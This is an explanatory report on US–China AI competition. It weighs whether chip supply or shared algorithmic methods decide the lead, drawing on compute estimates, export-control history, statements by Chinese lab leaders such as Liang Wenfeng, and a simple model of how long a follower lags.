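# Compute scarcity and algorithmic spillover in US–China AI competition

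## Compute, algorithms and the US–China contest: the background

The United States and China are far ahead of every other country in developing artificial intelligence (AI). Companies in both countries improve their systems by using more computing power, or compute, and by finding methods that get more out of the compute they have. A rival in the other country can learn a method from a published paper, gossip or the behaviour of the finished product. Compute comes from specialised chips in data centres, and since 2022 the US government has restricted which of those chips Chinese companies may buy. Researchers and officials disagree about whether this difference makes chips the only lasting advantage in the contest.

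### What a lab does with its chips

An AI model is a very large set of numbers called parameters. A computer runs the model by multiplying and adding these numbers, and trains it by repeatedly adjusting them to improve the output. An AI chip can do thousands of these calculations at once. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) use the standard approximation that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model with 6.1 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens, small by current standards, therefore needs about 3.7 × 10²² operations. The H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia, is rated at just under 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training runs achieve perhaps a quarter of that in practice. Training this model would take one H100 between four and five years, or a thousand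 H100s less than two days.

Most of the work in developing an AI model comes before the final training run. Researchers try out methods on models of various sizes, generate artificial training data and train versions that never reach the public. All of this uses experiment compute. The final training run then produces the model that the company releases. Inference, which means running the trained model to answer users or carry out tasks, continues for as long as anyone uses the model.

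Experiments cost far more than final training runs. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that only 9.6% of it went to the final runs behind its released models. They could repeat the estimate for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, because both disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Final runs took 22.6% of MiniMax's annual budget of $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million. These shares of spending probably understate final runs' share of the computation performed, since chips stand idle more often during experiments.

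Inference competes with research for the same chips. OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between the two in 2025, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, had a compute bill of $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026. Most of it went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers, according to Downing's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). A lab that runs short of chips while its products are popular has to cut experiments or limit usage.

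Chips differ in speed, so a count of chips says little about how much compute a company has. Analysts convert each stock into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s with the same rated arithmetic speed:

H100e = number of chips × (rated speed of the chip ÷ rated speed of an H100)

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* converts chips into H100 equivalents (H100e) by comparing their rated speeds, using 8-bit arithmetic where a chip supports it. One of Google's TPUv7s counts as about 2.3 H100e. By this measure, OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI lab 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. These estimates have wide margins (DeepMind's runs from 1 million to 2.5 million), and OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute from cloud companies. Epoch AI notes that a lab with a million H100e could run dozens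 of training runs at once on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

The unit measures arithmetic speed but ignores how fast a chip can fetch data from memory or exchange it with other chips, a weakness that matters particularly for China. The H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia designed around US export controls, has the same rated speed as the original but slower links to memory and to other chips, so it counts as one H100e although it does less useful work. The unit can also understate growth. The world's capacity to run AI agents, which depends heavily on memory and on links between chips, grew 4.6-fold in a year while rated compute grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

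### Getting more out of the same chips

Most early language models were "dense", meaning that every parameter was used to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides much of its network into blocks, called experts, and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. The model can therefore store a great deal of knowledge without running the whole network for every token.

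The Ling Team (2025) at the Chinese company Ant Group measured how much compute this saves in *Towards Greater Leverage*. It trained a dense model of 6.1 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model that used only 0.85 billion for any one token, both on the same trillion tokens. The second model performed as well as the first with less than a seventh of the compute. The rule of six operations per parameter per token gives the same answer, since 6.1 divided by 0.85 is a little over seven. On the single H100 from the earlier example, training would take about eight months instead of four to five years, if the chip ran as efficiently on both designs.

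Algorithmic progress is an improvement in method that reaches the same performance with less compute. Ho and colleagues count one algorithm as twice as good as another if it achieves the same result with half the compute. They estimated the pace from more than 200 evaluations of language models published between 2012 and 2023, and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Growth in compute contributed even more to the models' improvement over the same years. The estimate leaves out everything that developers do to a model after its initial training on text, such as teaching it to reason step by step, and a good deal of recent progress has come from that later work.

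A lab can use a better method to reach an existing level of performance with less compute, or to reach a higher level with the same amount. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures these two effects separately. The first suits a lab that is catching up, while a leading lab cares more about the performance it can now reach with all its compute.

Effective compute puts chips and methods into one number:

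effective compute = physical compute × efficiency of the algorithms

*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) describes a halving of the compute needed for a fixed performance as a doubling of effective compute. A lab with 100,000 H100e and methods four times as efficient as those of a reference year therefore has the same effective compute as a rival with 400,000 H100e and the reference-year methods.

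The formula is useful but somewhat too simple, because a method's efficiency can depend on how much compute a lab has. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the efficiency gained between 2017 and 2023 to two changes. One is the move from an older kind of network to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The other is a better balance between model size and training text. The 88% figure is measured on a logarithmic scale and relies partly on extrapolation. Both changes save more compute when the training budget is larger, so a lab with few chips may gain less from a borrowed method than the lab that invented it.

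Borrowing of this kind is algorithmic spillover, the spread of methods from the lab that discovered them to labs that did not fund the discovery. Denain and Wu list several routes: ideas spread through publications and rumours, and competitors can train on a leading model's output or study its behaviour to work out how it was built. Sometimes a competitor only needs to know that something is possible. Ant Group's paper is an example of spillover through publication, since American engineers can read it as easily as Chinese ones.

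If OpenAI used nine-tenths of its research compute to find out what to do, a competitor who already knew could in principle have built the same models with a tenth of that compute. No real follower knows that much, and the evidence that followers skip experiments is thin. Followers who skip them would be expected to use a larger share of their research compute on final runs than a leader does. MiniMax did, but its share falls to about 12% if its video models are left out, and Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu call the result inconclusive.

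### Which input is scarce

A lab's binding constraint is the input whose increase would most improve its results, given what it has of the others. Every lab would like more of every input, so saying that a lab "needs chips" doesn't show that chips are its binding constraint. A simple test for chips and methods is whether the lab would gain more from twice as many chips or from its rival's methods.

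Taken at face value, the formula for effective compute implies that doubling a lab's chips doubles its effective compute, while adopting a rival's methods multiplies it by however much more efficient they are than the lab's own. The methods are therefore worth more only if they are more than twice as efficient. At the historical pace that Ho and colleagues measured, methods become twice as efficient in eight months, so the two options are worth the same to a lab whose methods are eight months behind. Given the uncertainty in the estimate, that break-even point could be anywhere from 5 to 14 months. At the measured pace, a lab four months behind would gain a factor of about 1.4 from the rival's methods and should prefer the chips, while a lab sixteen months behind would gain a factor of four and should prefer the methods.

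The answer therefore differs from lab to lab. A company at the frontier, the group of the most capable models and their makers, gains little from its rivals' methods because it has little to copy. The answer also depends on the goal. A firm with a good model and millions of waiting customers needs chips for inference, and a rival's method for cheaper training will not help it serve them. The answer also changes over time, because a new method may be worth a great deal while one company has it and very little a year later, when everyone does.

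Doubling is a convention, and for some companies it would be a modest increase. OpenAI's research compute budget for 2024 was about 35 times the one MiniMax disclosed for the year to September 2025, so MiniMax could double its chips five times and still have less. Energy is another possible constraint, alongside chips and methods. In *6 Graphs That Show Where the U.S. Leads China on AI* (Ostrovsky, 2026), the semiconductor historian Chris Miller says energy is the key input in which the United States is least competitive. An American company with chips on order but no power for them would fail the test for a different reason than a Chinese one.

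### Who makes the chips

No single country makes an AI chip from start to finish. Nvidia, in California, designs the most widely used ones. According to *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the Washington think tank IAPS, designing a chip takes a year or longer and produces a set of files that describe its physical layout. A factory then uses the files to build the circuits on thin discs of silicon. TSMC, in Taiwan, does this for nearly all advanced AI chips, and it prints the finest circuits with lithography machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, can supply. The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory placed beside it to deliver data fast enough. Two South Korean firms, SK Hynix and Samsung, supply most of it. Analysts call a step like TSMC's or ASML's a chokepoint, because so few suppliers control it that a government can cut others off. China has its own chip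 designers, most notably Huawei, but Huawei cannot freely use these suppliers.

### From the first controls to late 2026

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that writes and enforces export controls, issued the first broad limits on selling China advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. BIS tightened the limits a year later. By July 2024 Liang Wenfeng, who runs the Chinese lab DeepSeek, was calling the chip bans his company's main problem.

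Few people outside the industry had heard of DeepSeek until it released a model called R1 on January 20, 2025, the day of Donald Trump's second inauguration. Industry figures called the release a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957. Gul (2026) recalls in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that US technology stocks lost $1 trillion in value. R1 is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. DeepSeek also published an account of how it trained the model.

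People drew opposite lessons from R1. Some concluded that the export controls had failed and that chips must matter less than Washington had supposed, because a little-known company with restricted chips had come close to the best American models through good engineering. Others concluded that chips now mattered more. They reasoned that if any team might find a strong method and publish it, nobody keeps a lead in methods for long, and the advantage passes to whoever can run the same methods on more hardware. R1 was not enough evidence to settle the disagreement, because it showed what one team had managed with the chips it had, not what that team would have done with ten times as many.

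Both views were still common in 2026. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Ostrovsky in January that limited access to advanced chips had been the main constraint on China's progress. In September, *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) described Chinese companies that were catching up with less compute by being more efficient. US federal agencies offered a different explanation, accusing six of these companies of training on American models.

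In late 2026 the strongest public models are American. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra score highest on an index that combines many ability tests, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Gul contrasts three American frontier companies with a changing group of dozens in China. In *China closes AI technology gap with the U.S.*, the Associated Press reporters Chan and Castillo (2026) name Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba among those advancing fastest. Moonshot makes the Kimi models and Alibaba the Qwen series. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model at cybersecurity tasks in October, matching the level the best closed models had reached six or seven months earlier.

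Estimates of the overall gap are also measured in months. Ostrovsky reported in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models, from any country, have since trailed the best closed ones by about four months. The hardware gap is much larger. About 72% of the AI compute shipped since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

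## What Chinese lab leaders say holds them back

### Liang Wenfeng in 2024

In July 2024, an interviewer from an offshoot of the Chinese business outlet 36Kr asked Liang Wenfeng whether DeepSeek planned to raise money. Liang answered that the problem was bans on shipments of advanced chips, and that money had never been an issue. DeepSeek had no outside investors at the time. High-Flyer, the hedge fund Liang ran, paid for the lab and had built up a reserve of 10,000 A100s, the generation of Nvidia chip before the H100. ChinaTalk, a newsletter that covers Chinese technology, published the interview in English as *Deepseek*.

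Liang was comparing chips with money, not with methods. Elsewhere in the interview, he estimated that China's best labs needed twice the compute of the world's best for the same result because their model designs and training were weaker, and twice as much again because they learned less from the same data. A lab that needs four times the compute would gain more from its rivals' methods than from twice as many chips. By Liang's numbers, then, methods were the binding constraint for Chinese labs in general. DeepSeek itself was probably less far behind, since it had just released V2, a model whose design impressed engineers in Silicon Valley.

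He did not expect either side to keep a lead in methods for long. Keeping methods secret gives a company only a temporary advantage, he said, and even OpenAI could not stop others from catching up. DeepSeek therefore published its methods and counted on competitors being unable to copy its team. He added that copying still takes time and money. Nvidia's chips hold no secrets in theory, he said, but a newcomer would have to build a team from nothing and catch up with a product that keeps improving. On this view, chip technology also spreads, but far more slowly than AI methods.

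Liang also said in the interview that, apart from chips, Chinese companies were held back by a lack of confidence and by not knowing how to organise talented people to innovate. They had enough capital to do so, he said. He thought the real gap was between originality and imitation, rather than the one or two years by which China is often said to lag.

### The AGI-Next summit

On January 10, 2026, Tsinghua University and Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) held a meeting in Beijing called AGI-Next. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any mental work a person can.) Panel moderator Li Guangmi asked how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) translates about half of the proceedings.

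Justin Lin (Lin Junyang), the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, called it a dangerous question and put the chance at 20%, which he described as already very optimistic. He said American compute might be ten to a hundred times China's. He also said that OpenAI and its American rivals put a huge amount of their compute into research on the next generation of models, while his own side spent most of what it had on meeting commitments to customers.

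Lin's ratio looks too high for the two countries as a whole. Epoch AI's estimates of where AI compute has gone since 2022 imply a ratio of about seven to one. Lin's figure better fits individual companies such as OpenAI and MiniMax, whose research budgets differ 35-fold. His other point, about how Alibaba uses its chips, may be more important, and he saw that first-hand. If customers took up 80% of a lab's chips (Lin gave no figure), doubling the stock while serving the same customers would multiply the compute left for experiments by six. A chip shortage at such a lab would mostly limit its research.

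Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder and chief scientist, was more pessimistic about the trend. He said in his keynote that Chinese companies led in open-weight models, but that this proved little because the strongest American models are closed, and that the gap "might still be widening". In the milder translation in Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* (2026), he says that the gap may not have narrowed. Caixin's *AI Industry at a Turning Point as Chatbots Hit Their Limits* (2026) attributes to the speakers in general the view that the gap was wide and could grow. Estimates of the lag from public tests have not grown since January, which so far counts against Tang's view. But those tests cover only released models, and he may have been thinking of work that American labs had not yet shown.

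Tang blamed none of this on chips and spoke instead of a gap in research, especially in company labs. He asked for a business environment that would give clever people more time to innovate. He also called adding more compute the dumbest way to make progress, and proposed judging labs by "intelligence efficiency", the improvement they get per unit of investment. That measure favors a company with few chips. His remark about the research gap deserves more weight because it went against the interests of Zhipu, which had listed its shares that same month.

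Yao Shunyu, who had left OpenAI for Tencent, thought China's chances were quite good, but one condition he raised was whether it could make enough chips if compute became the bottleneck. He said China had plenty of electricity but was weak in production capacity, especially lithography machines, and in the software that developers use with the chips. Another obstacle, he said, was that Chinese businesses are less willing than American ones to pay for AI.

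Yao considered the human obstacles more important than either. He said that once somebody has proved an idea works, Chinese teams reproduce it within months and often improve on it with very few chips. But few people will work on a problem such as long-term memory, where nobody knows whether a solution exists. He suggested that the core issue might be whether China could originate a new approach. Yao had worked in both countries, so his account is useful evidence of algorithmic spillover. It also implies that a Chinese lab with as many chips as OpenAI might still rely on ideas proved elsewhere.

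### The leaked investor meeting

In May 2026 Liang spoke for almost four hours to investors in DeepSeek's first outside funding round, which raised more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion). In late July a document that appeared to be a transcript of the talk spread through Chinese chat groups. The business site Huxiu (虎嗅网) reposted it as *梁文锋投资者交流会* (2026). Huxiu warned that speech-recognition software had produced the text and an AI had tidied it, that the speakers were not labeled, and that names and figures might be wrong. Huxiu had not heard the recording.

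Neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed that the document is genuine, but an institution that had invested in DeepSeek vouched for the meeting and the content to the National Business Daily, as 李 and 温 (2026) report in *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*. A few days after the leak, DeepSeek suspended its next funding round, partly because the online reports had frustrated Liang, according to people who spoke to Fan and Li (2026) for *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*. A forgery might have frustrated him too, but the investor's word makes one unlikely, so the general argument is probably his. The numbers are less reliable, and some have already changed in retelling. For example, the search-engine summary of Huxiu's page gives DeepSeek's stock of chips as the stock of all China.

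Liang's main claim was that every visible difference between China and the United States, whether in talent, model abilities or applications, came down to compute, according to Zhang's report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. He said Chinese companies could not buy the chips and also invested much less than American ones. His point about investment was a change from 2024, when he had said that money was not the problem.

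Liang gave the example of model size, putting the largest American models at about 800 billion active parameters (those used for any one token) and the largest Chinese ones at tens of billions. Training a model of the American size on the same text would therefore take roughly ten times the compute. He estimated that DeepSeek would need 50,000 GB300s, a much newer Nvidia chip than the H100, for training alone, not counting research. DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, the family that includes the H100, and most had arrived in the previous two months. According to 李 and 温, Liang said that even the full 50 billion yuan would not pay for such a model. American labs don't disclose their parameter counts, so the 800 billion figure is either Liang's guess or something he had heard.

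He also said that DeepSeek chooses the size of its models based on the chips it has. He added that people in Silicon Valley might worry that larger models were bringing smaller gains, but DeepSeek had never had enough compute to find out. This is good evidence that compute is a binding constraint, because he described a decision that would change if DeepSeek had more chips.

Liang's best-known claim from the meeting, that DeepSeek did its work with one-twentieth of American compute, is harder to interpret. Twenty times DeepSeek's 20,000 chips is 400,000, but Epoch AI estimates that each of the five leading American labs had more than that at the end of 2025. OpenAI had about 85 times as much compute as DeepSeek, or more than 40 times as much counting only the share it used for research. Liang seems to have meant the compute used to get comparable results, not the number of chips each side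 owned. If so, he was boasting about DeepSeek's efficiency as much as complaining about scarce compute.

News reports disagree about how far behind Liang said DeepSeek was. Zhang gives 12 to 18 months, while Li (2026), in *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*, gives six to 18. The fullest record of Liang's remarks, compiled by the news site Tencent Tech, appears on the financial site Wallstreetcn as 华尔街见闻's *4小时、118个回答，梁文锋内部交流回应一切*. In it, he says 12 months, then 12 to 18, then six to 12, then, to put it simply, two years, and in his next remark one to two years. Each outlet reported only part of this, and none of the figures can count as a considered estimate. He was clearer about his goal, which was to cut the lag to six months or even three while still using a fraction of American compute.

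### Where Liang's account conflicts with itself

Some of what Liang told the investors suggests that compute is not the only constraint. According to Tencent Tech's record, he said that neither money nor resources were a problem for DeepSeek, and that its one essential interest was keeping the team together. Any other shortage would delay it by six months or a year at most. He blamed some of China's difficulty on waste, because too many Chinese companies were building the same kind of model, compared with perhaps three in the United States. He also said that sales to businesses depended on demand rather than compute, which is nearly the reverse of what Lin had described at Alibaba.

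Liang also described the labelling of training data as a limit. In the part of the question-and-answer session translated by the research firm Momentum Works (2026), he said that about half of DeepSeek's core researchers were working on it. In one answer he said that high-quality labelling cost more than DeepSeek could afford, but two questions later he said that the obstacle was time and that neither money nor chips would speed up the work. He said that American labs had started earlier, and he expected Chinese labs to have the problem mostly under control within a year.

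Liang's remarks, taken from a tidied machine transcript of four hours of talk, are not entirely consistent, but most of them fit together if he was distinguishing temporary shortages from a lasting one. He expected companies to train enough engineers within two or three years and to catch up on data within one. He gave no date for matching American compute, although he was hopeful about Huawei's hardware. He also thought the chip shortage made the talent gap worse, because researchers with few chips run fewer experiments and so learn less.

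He told the investors that DeepSeek would buy as many chips as it could at a reasonable price, and that its purchasing department would have done extremely well if it managed to spend 20 billion yuan in 2026. The company had raised 50 billion yuan, which was too little for the largest kind of model but two and a half times what it could hope to spend on chips that year. Doubling the supply of chips would therefore have helped DeepSeek far more in 2026 than doubling its budget.

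### What the speakers had to gain

Liang was trying to raise money from the people he was addressing, and a shortage of compute is a reassuring reason to give investors for being behind. Money and time might fix it, whereas a shortage of ability would alarm them. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, an essay on the leaked minutes, notes that a follower also has an interest in hoping that the race is far from over. But Liang told the investors that their 50 billion yuan would not pay for one model of the largest size, which he could easily have left out. The meeting was private, so he was not lobbying Washington, and ChinaTalk reports him saying that DeepSeek could get some "noncompliant chips", which he would be unlikely to say to an American audience.

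The speakers at AGI-Next had a larger audience and a shared interest in getting more resources. Li Guangmi closed the panel by calling for more capital and compute for China's young researchers. Yet not all the panellists gave the chip shortage as their main explanation. Yao, the only one who ranked the obstacles, put appetite for risk above hardware.

Zhang Chi, who has less to gain from pessimism, worked at ByteDance's AI lab, Seed, from 2025 to 2026 and now teaches at Peking University. In a podcast interview, Into Asia's *A Year Inside ByteDance's AI Lab*, he said he thought the gap with the leading American labs was widening. This supports Tang's view of the trend but isn't evidence that chips are the cause.

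### Shanghai, July 2026

Foreign visitors to the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai heard a calmer account a few days before the leak. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), a collection of reports for the Asia Society, describes compute scarcity as "a managed condition rather than a crisis". Chinese labs still wanted more of the best chips, but they had reorganised their work to manage without them. Part of the burden fell on engineers, who had to do a lot of work to adapt models to Chinese chips. Practitioners told Graylin that frontier training still relied mainly on recent Nvidia hardware, which labs accessed through partners abroad.

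A company can plan around a chip shortage for years and still be slowed by it, so calling the shortage managed does not contradict what Liang told his investors. Triolo, for example, thinks Moonshot will keep training its main models on Nvidia's newer chips if it can get thousands of them, partly because its researchers get more done that way. He expects it to move other work, such as serving users and fine-tuning, to Huawei's chips first.

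The most frequent request from the people the visitors met was that Washington take Chinese companies off its sanctions and export-control lists, which Alibaba and Tencent were lobbying for. They also wanted access to TSMC's factories, which seemed easier to get than ASML's most advanced lithography machines. Lobbying like this can bias what people say in either direction, since they have a reason to say that the controls hurt if they want relief, or that Chinese labs are coping if they want Washington to think the controls are pointless.

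Several of Graylin's contacts said that chip restrictions make AI less safe, because a lab with little compute will skimp on testing, and that a government serious about safety would let China have more chips. The mechanism is plausible, but this argument deserves particular suspicion because Graylin also found that the leading Chinese labs generally treat safety as a matter of obeying regulations, not as a research priority of their own. The labs would probably have used extra chips for training and serving customers first.

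### Does scarcity breed invention?

Lin asked at AGI-Next whether innovation comes from the rich or the poor. He said rich labs waste chips on training runs that turn out to be useless, while poor labs have to design their algorithms and computing systems together to get the most out of both. Liang made a similar argument to his investors: with a fixed amount of compute, a lab that computes more efficiently can build a larger model. He thought American companies had developed this skill less because they needed it less.

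Some evidence supports them. DeepSeek's V2 used a new method for handling text it had already processed, which cut the memory this requires to between 5% and 13% of the usual amount. Yang Zhilin, Moonshot's founder, told AGI-Next that his team had doubled what its models learn from each token by changing the algorithm that adjusts the parameters during training. Hugging Face, which hosts most of the world's open-weight models, argues in *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* that chip scarcity probably prompted many of the innovations that Chinese labs have shared openly. None of this shows what the same engineers would have done with more chips. They might have found the same savings and trained larger models as well.

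Lin saw some chance, though not a large one, that scarcity would force a breakthrough in China, but he did not think scarcity was enough on its own. In 2021 Alibaba's chip designers asked him whether AI models would still have the same basic design in three years, the time it takes to develop a new chip. He couldn't tell them, and neither side understood the other's work. The design did stay the same, and Lin now regrets not pushing for a chip built around it.

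A shortage of chips may also affect which inventions a lab can make. Liang told his investors that exploratory research uses very few chips and mostly needs ideas, although he had also said that Chinese researchers were held back because they could run so few experiments. Both can be true if thinking of a method takes little compute and testing it in a large model takes a lot. In that case, scarcity would favour improving on what labs already know how to do, which Yao said Chinese teams were good at. Those improvements are also easy to share. DeepSeek published the design of V2, and the former OpenAI employee Andrew Carr soon applied its training set-up to his own models.

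## The argument that shared ideas leave chips as the lasting advantage

Carr could use DeepSeek's training set-up because DeepSeek had published it. Chips do not travel that way. A company that wants ten thousand more of them needs a factory with spare capacity and a government that allows the sale. Several analysts conclude from this difference that compute will decide who leads in AI. Their argument has four premises:

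1. Methods spread quickly between labs in the two countries, whoever discovers them.
2. Advanced chips do not, because the United States and its allies control the supply.
3. A lab's results depend on its effective compute, the product of its chips and its methods.
4. No shortcut helps the side with fewer chips much more than it helps the other side.

If all four are true, a lead in methods lasts only until the other side copies it, while a lead in chips lasts as long as the supply stays unequal. Chips and methods multiply, so a lab with a tenth of the chips and the same methods has a tenth of the effective compute, however good the methods become. If they merely added up, good enough methods could make up for a small stock of chips.

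### Who makes the argument

AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, gives the fullest version of this argument in *Why America Wins*. The group argues that "algorithmic secrets are leaky" because labs read each other's papers, study each other's products and hire each other's researchers. It estimated that the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China about 15%, and expected those shares to hold through 2027.

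The group also considers whether China could make up for having fewer chips by having more researchers. In its model of AI research, a thousand times as many researchers, all as productive as the best in the field today, would speed up progress only 25-fold, because they would all need chips to test their ideas. A two- to fourfold Chinese advantage in talent would then hardly matter. The 25-fold figure comes from the model rather than from data, but Liang also told his investors that researchers with few chips learn less.

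Lennart Heim, who studies compute and AI policy, starts from similar premises in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) but reaches a different conclusion. He expected Chinese models to match American ones during 2025 despite the chip shortage, because a single leading model takes only a fraction of a country's compute. He compares this to a manufacturer with few production lines, which can still build one flagship product but not many things at once. Heim argues that the American advantage is total compute, 77% of the world's against China's 12%, which lets the United States run more AI systems and keep more labs at the frontier.

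Captain Kyle Dotterrer, in a 2026 essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, calls the rapid spread of methods "idea fluidity". He thinks rivals now copy a breakthrough within months or even weeks, but he doubts that Washington can withhold the chips. The physics of nuclear fission has been public for most of a century, yet only nine countries have built a bomb, because governments can control enriched uranium. AI chips, by contrast, are sold commercially around the world, and in December 2025 the White House allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers. Dotterrer concludes that if chips spread too, the advantage goes to whoever puts AI to use fastest.

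### A method that both sides use

According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), a shortcut can help a lab with less compute keep up only if it improves that lab's efficiency much more than its rival's. Suppose one lab has 100,000 H100e and another has 10,000, and both adopt a method that triples their efficiency. Their effective compute rises to 300,000 and 30,000 H100e, so the gap is still tenfold.

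Epoch AI considers how a lab with a tenth of its rivals' compute might catch up. It could try to invent better methods faster than they do, but testing methods takes compute, and the richest labs can also outbid it for researchers. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power. The lab could also copy its rivals' methods, but they can copy its methods too. Copying also takes time, because a lab that understood a rival's new model on the day of its release might still need three months to train its own.

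The remaining way to narrow the gap is to train on a stronger model's answers. This favours the follower, since the leader has no stronger model to learn from. Epoch AI guesses that it shrinks a tenfold gap severalfold without closing it. If so, the fourth premise is only partly true.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, built a simple model of how improvements that everyone shares affect rich and poor developers. They adapted it from Tucker and colleagues' *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), which had treated training data in the same way. In the newer model, an AI system's performance p depends on the money i that a developer invests in training compute:

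p = f(i)

The function f combines the amount of computation a dollar buys with the performance that algorithms get out of it. As chips get cheaper and algorithms improve, f rises, and it costs less to reach a given level of performance. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A rise in f also lets developers build a better model on the same budget, which is the performance effect. The same improvement that lets a follower afford the previous best model therefore lets the leader build a better one.

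Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual. After a first round of improvements, only the large investor can train a model with some new capability. After further rounds, the company can train one too, and then the individual, but by then the large investor has moved on and still leads.

The lead shrinks if performance reaches a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget no longer improves them much. The lead can also grow, because the largest investors have raised their spending faster than everyone else and increasingly keep their methods secret. The model does not estimate how long a follower needs to reach a given level.

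### How long the lag should be

The formula for effective compute can supply that number. Suppose the leader's compute grows at a rate g_C and the efficiency of its algorithms at a rate g_A, both measured as the natural logarithm of the growth factor per year. Its effective compute E at time t is then:

E(t) = E(0) × e^((g_C + g_A) × t)

A follower has 1/R of the leader's compute and uses the methods that the leader had d years ago. Its effective compute is:

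E(t) × e^(−g_A × d) ÷ R

The follower's lag, L, is the time since the leader was at the follower's present level. Setting E(t − L) equal to the follower's effective compute and taking logarithms gives:

L = (ln R + g_A × d) ÷ (g_C + g_A)

Pilz and colleagues cite research finding that the compute used for the largest training runs doubled about every six months after 2010. That is a fourfold increase each year, so g_C is ln 4, or 1.39. Epoch AI's estimates for GPT-4 in March 2023 and xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025 fit the same trend, with the largest runs growing by a factor of about 3.9 a year. For algorithms, Ho and colleagues measured a halving time of eight months, so g_A is 1.04. That is a 2.8-fold gain each year, close to the threefold gain that Dotterrer gives.

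A tenfold compute gap is a reasonable starting point, since Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. If methods take six months to reach the follower, the lag is:

L = (2.30 + 1.04 × 0.5) ÷ (1.39 + 1.04) = 1.16 years, or about 14 months

Chips account for 11.4 of the 14 months, about four-fifths. The table gives the lag in months for other compute gaps and other delays.

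| Leader's compute ÷ follower's | Methods arrive at once | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.4 | 6.0 | 8.6 |
| 4 | 6.9 | 9.4 | 12.0 |
| 10 | 11.4 | 14.0 | 16.5 |
| 30 | 16.8 | 19.4 | 22.0 |

A six-month delay in methods sets the follower back only 2.6 months, because better methods provide less than half of the growth in effective compute. The 14-month lag varies only between 12 and 16 months across the rates of algorithmic progress that Ho and colleagues consider plausible, in which the compute needed for a given performance halves every 5 to 14 months. This is consistent with Scott Alexander's rule of thumb, in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten), that ten times the compute is worth one to two years.

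### How far behind Chinese models are

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's results on many tests into a single estimate of its ability, adjusting for each test's difficulty. On this index, every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. Epoch AI found that Chinese models lagged by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. China therefore did not catch up in 2025, as Heim had expected it to, but its labs were much closer than the formula implies.

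Measurements from 2026 mostly show a shorter lag. After Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July, scaling01 (2026) calculated a preliminary ECI score that put the model 4.4 to 5.3 months behind, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found a longer lag for DeepSeek's V4 Pro, which it rated level with GPT-5, a model eight months older. CAISI also reported that the gap was widening, but The Decoder pointed out that independent measurements showed it roughly constant.

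Two indexes from the testing company Artificial Analysis tend to give shorter lags. On one of them, scaling01 put Kimi K3 about a month and a half behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used the other and counted the days from the release of the first public closed model with a given score to the day an open-weight model with that score became available. By this method, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind and Kimi K3 was 95. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, but the figure had reached 93 by December 3 because it rises every day until a better open model appears.

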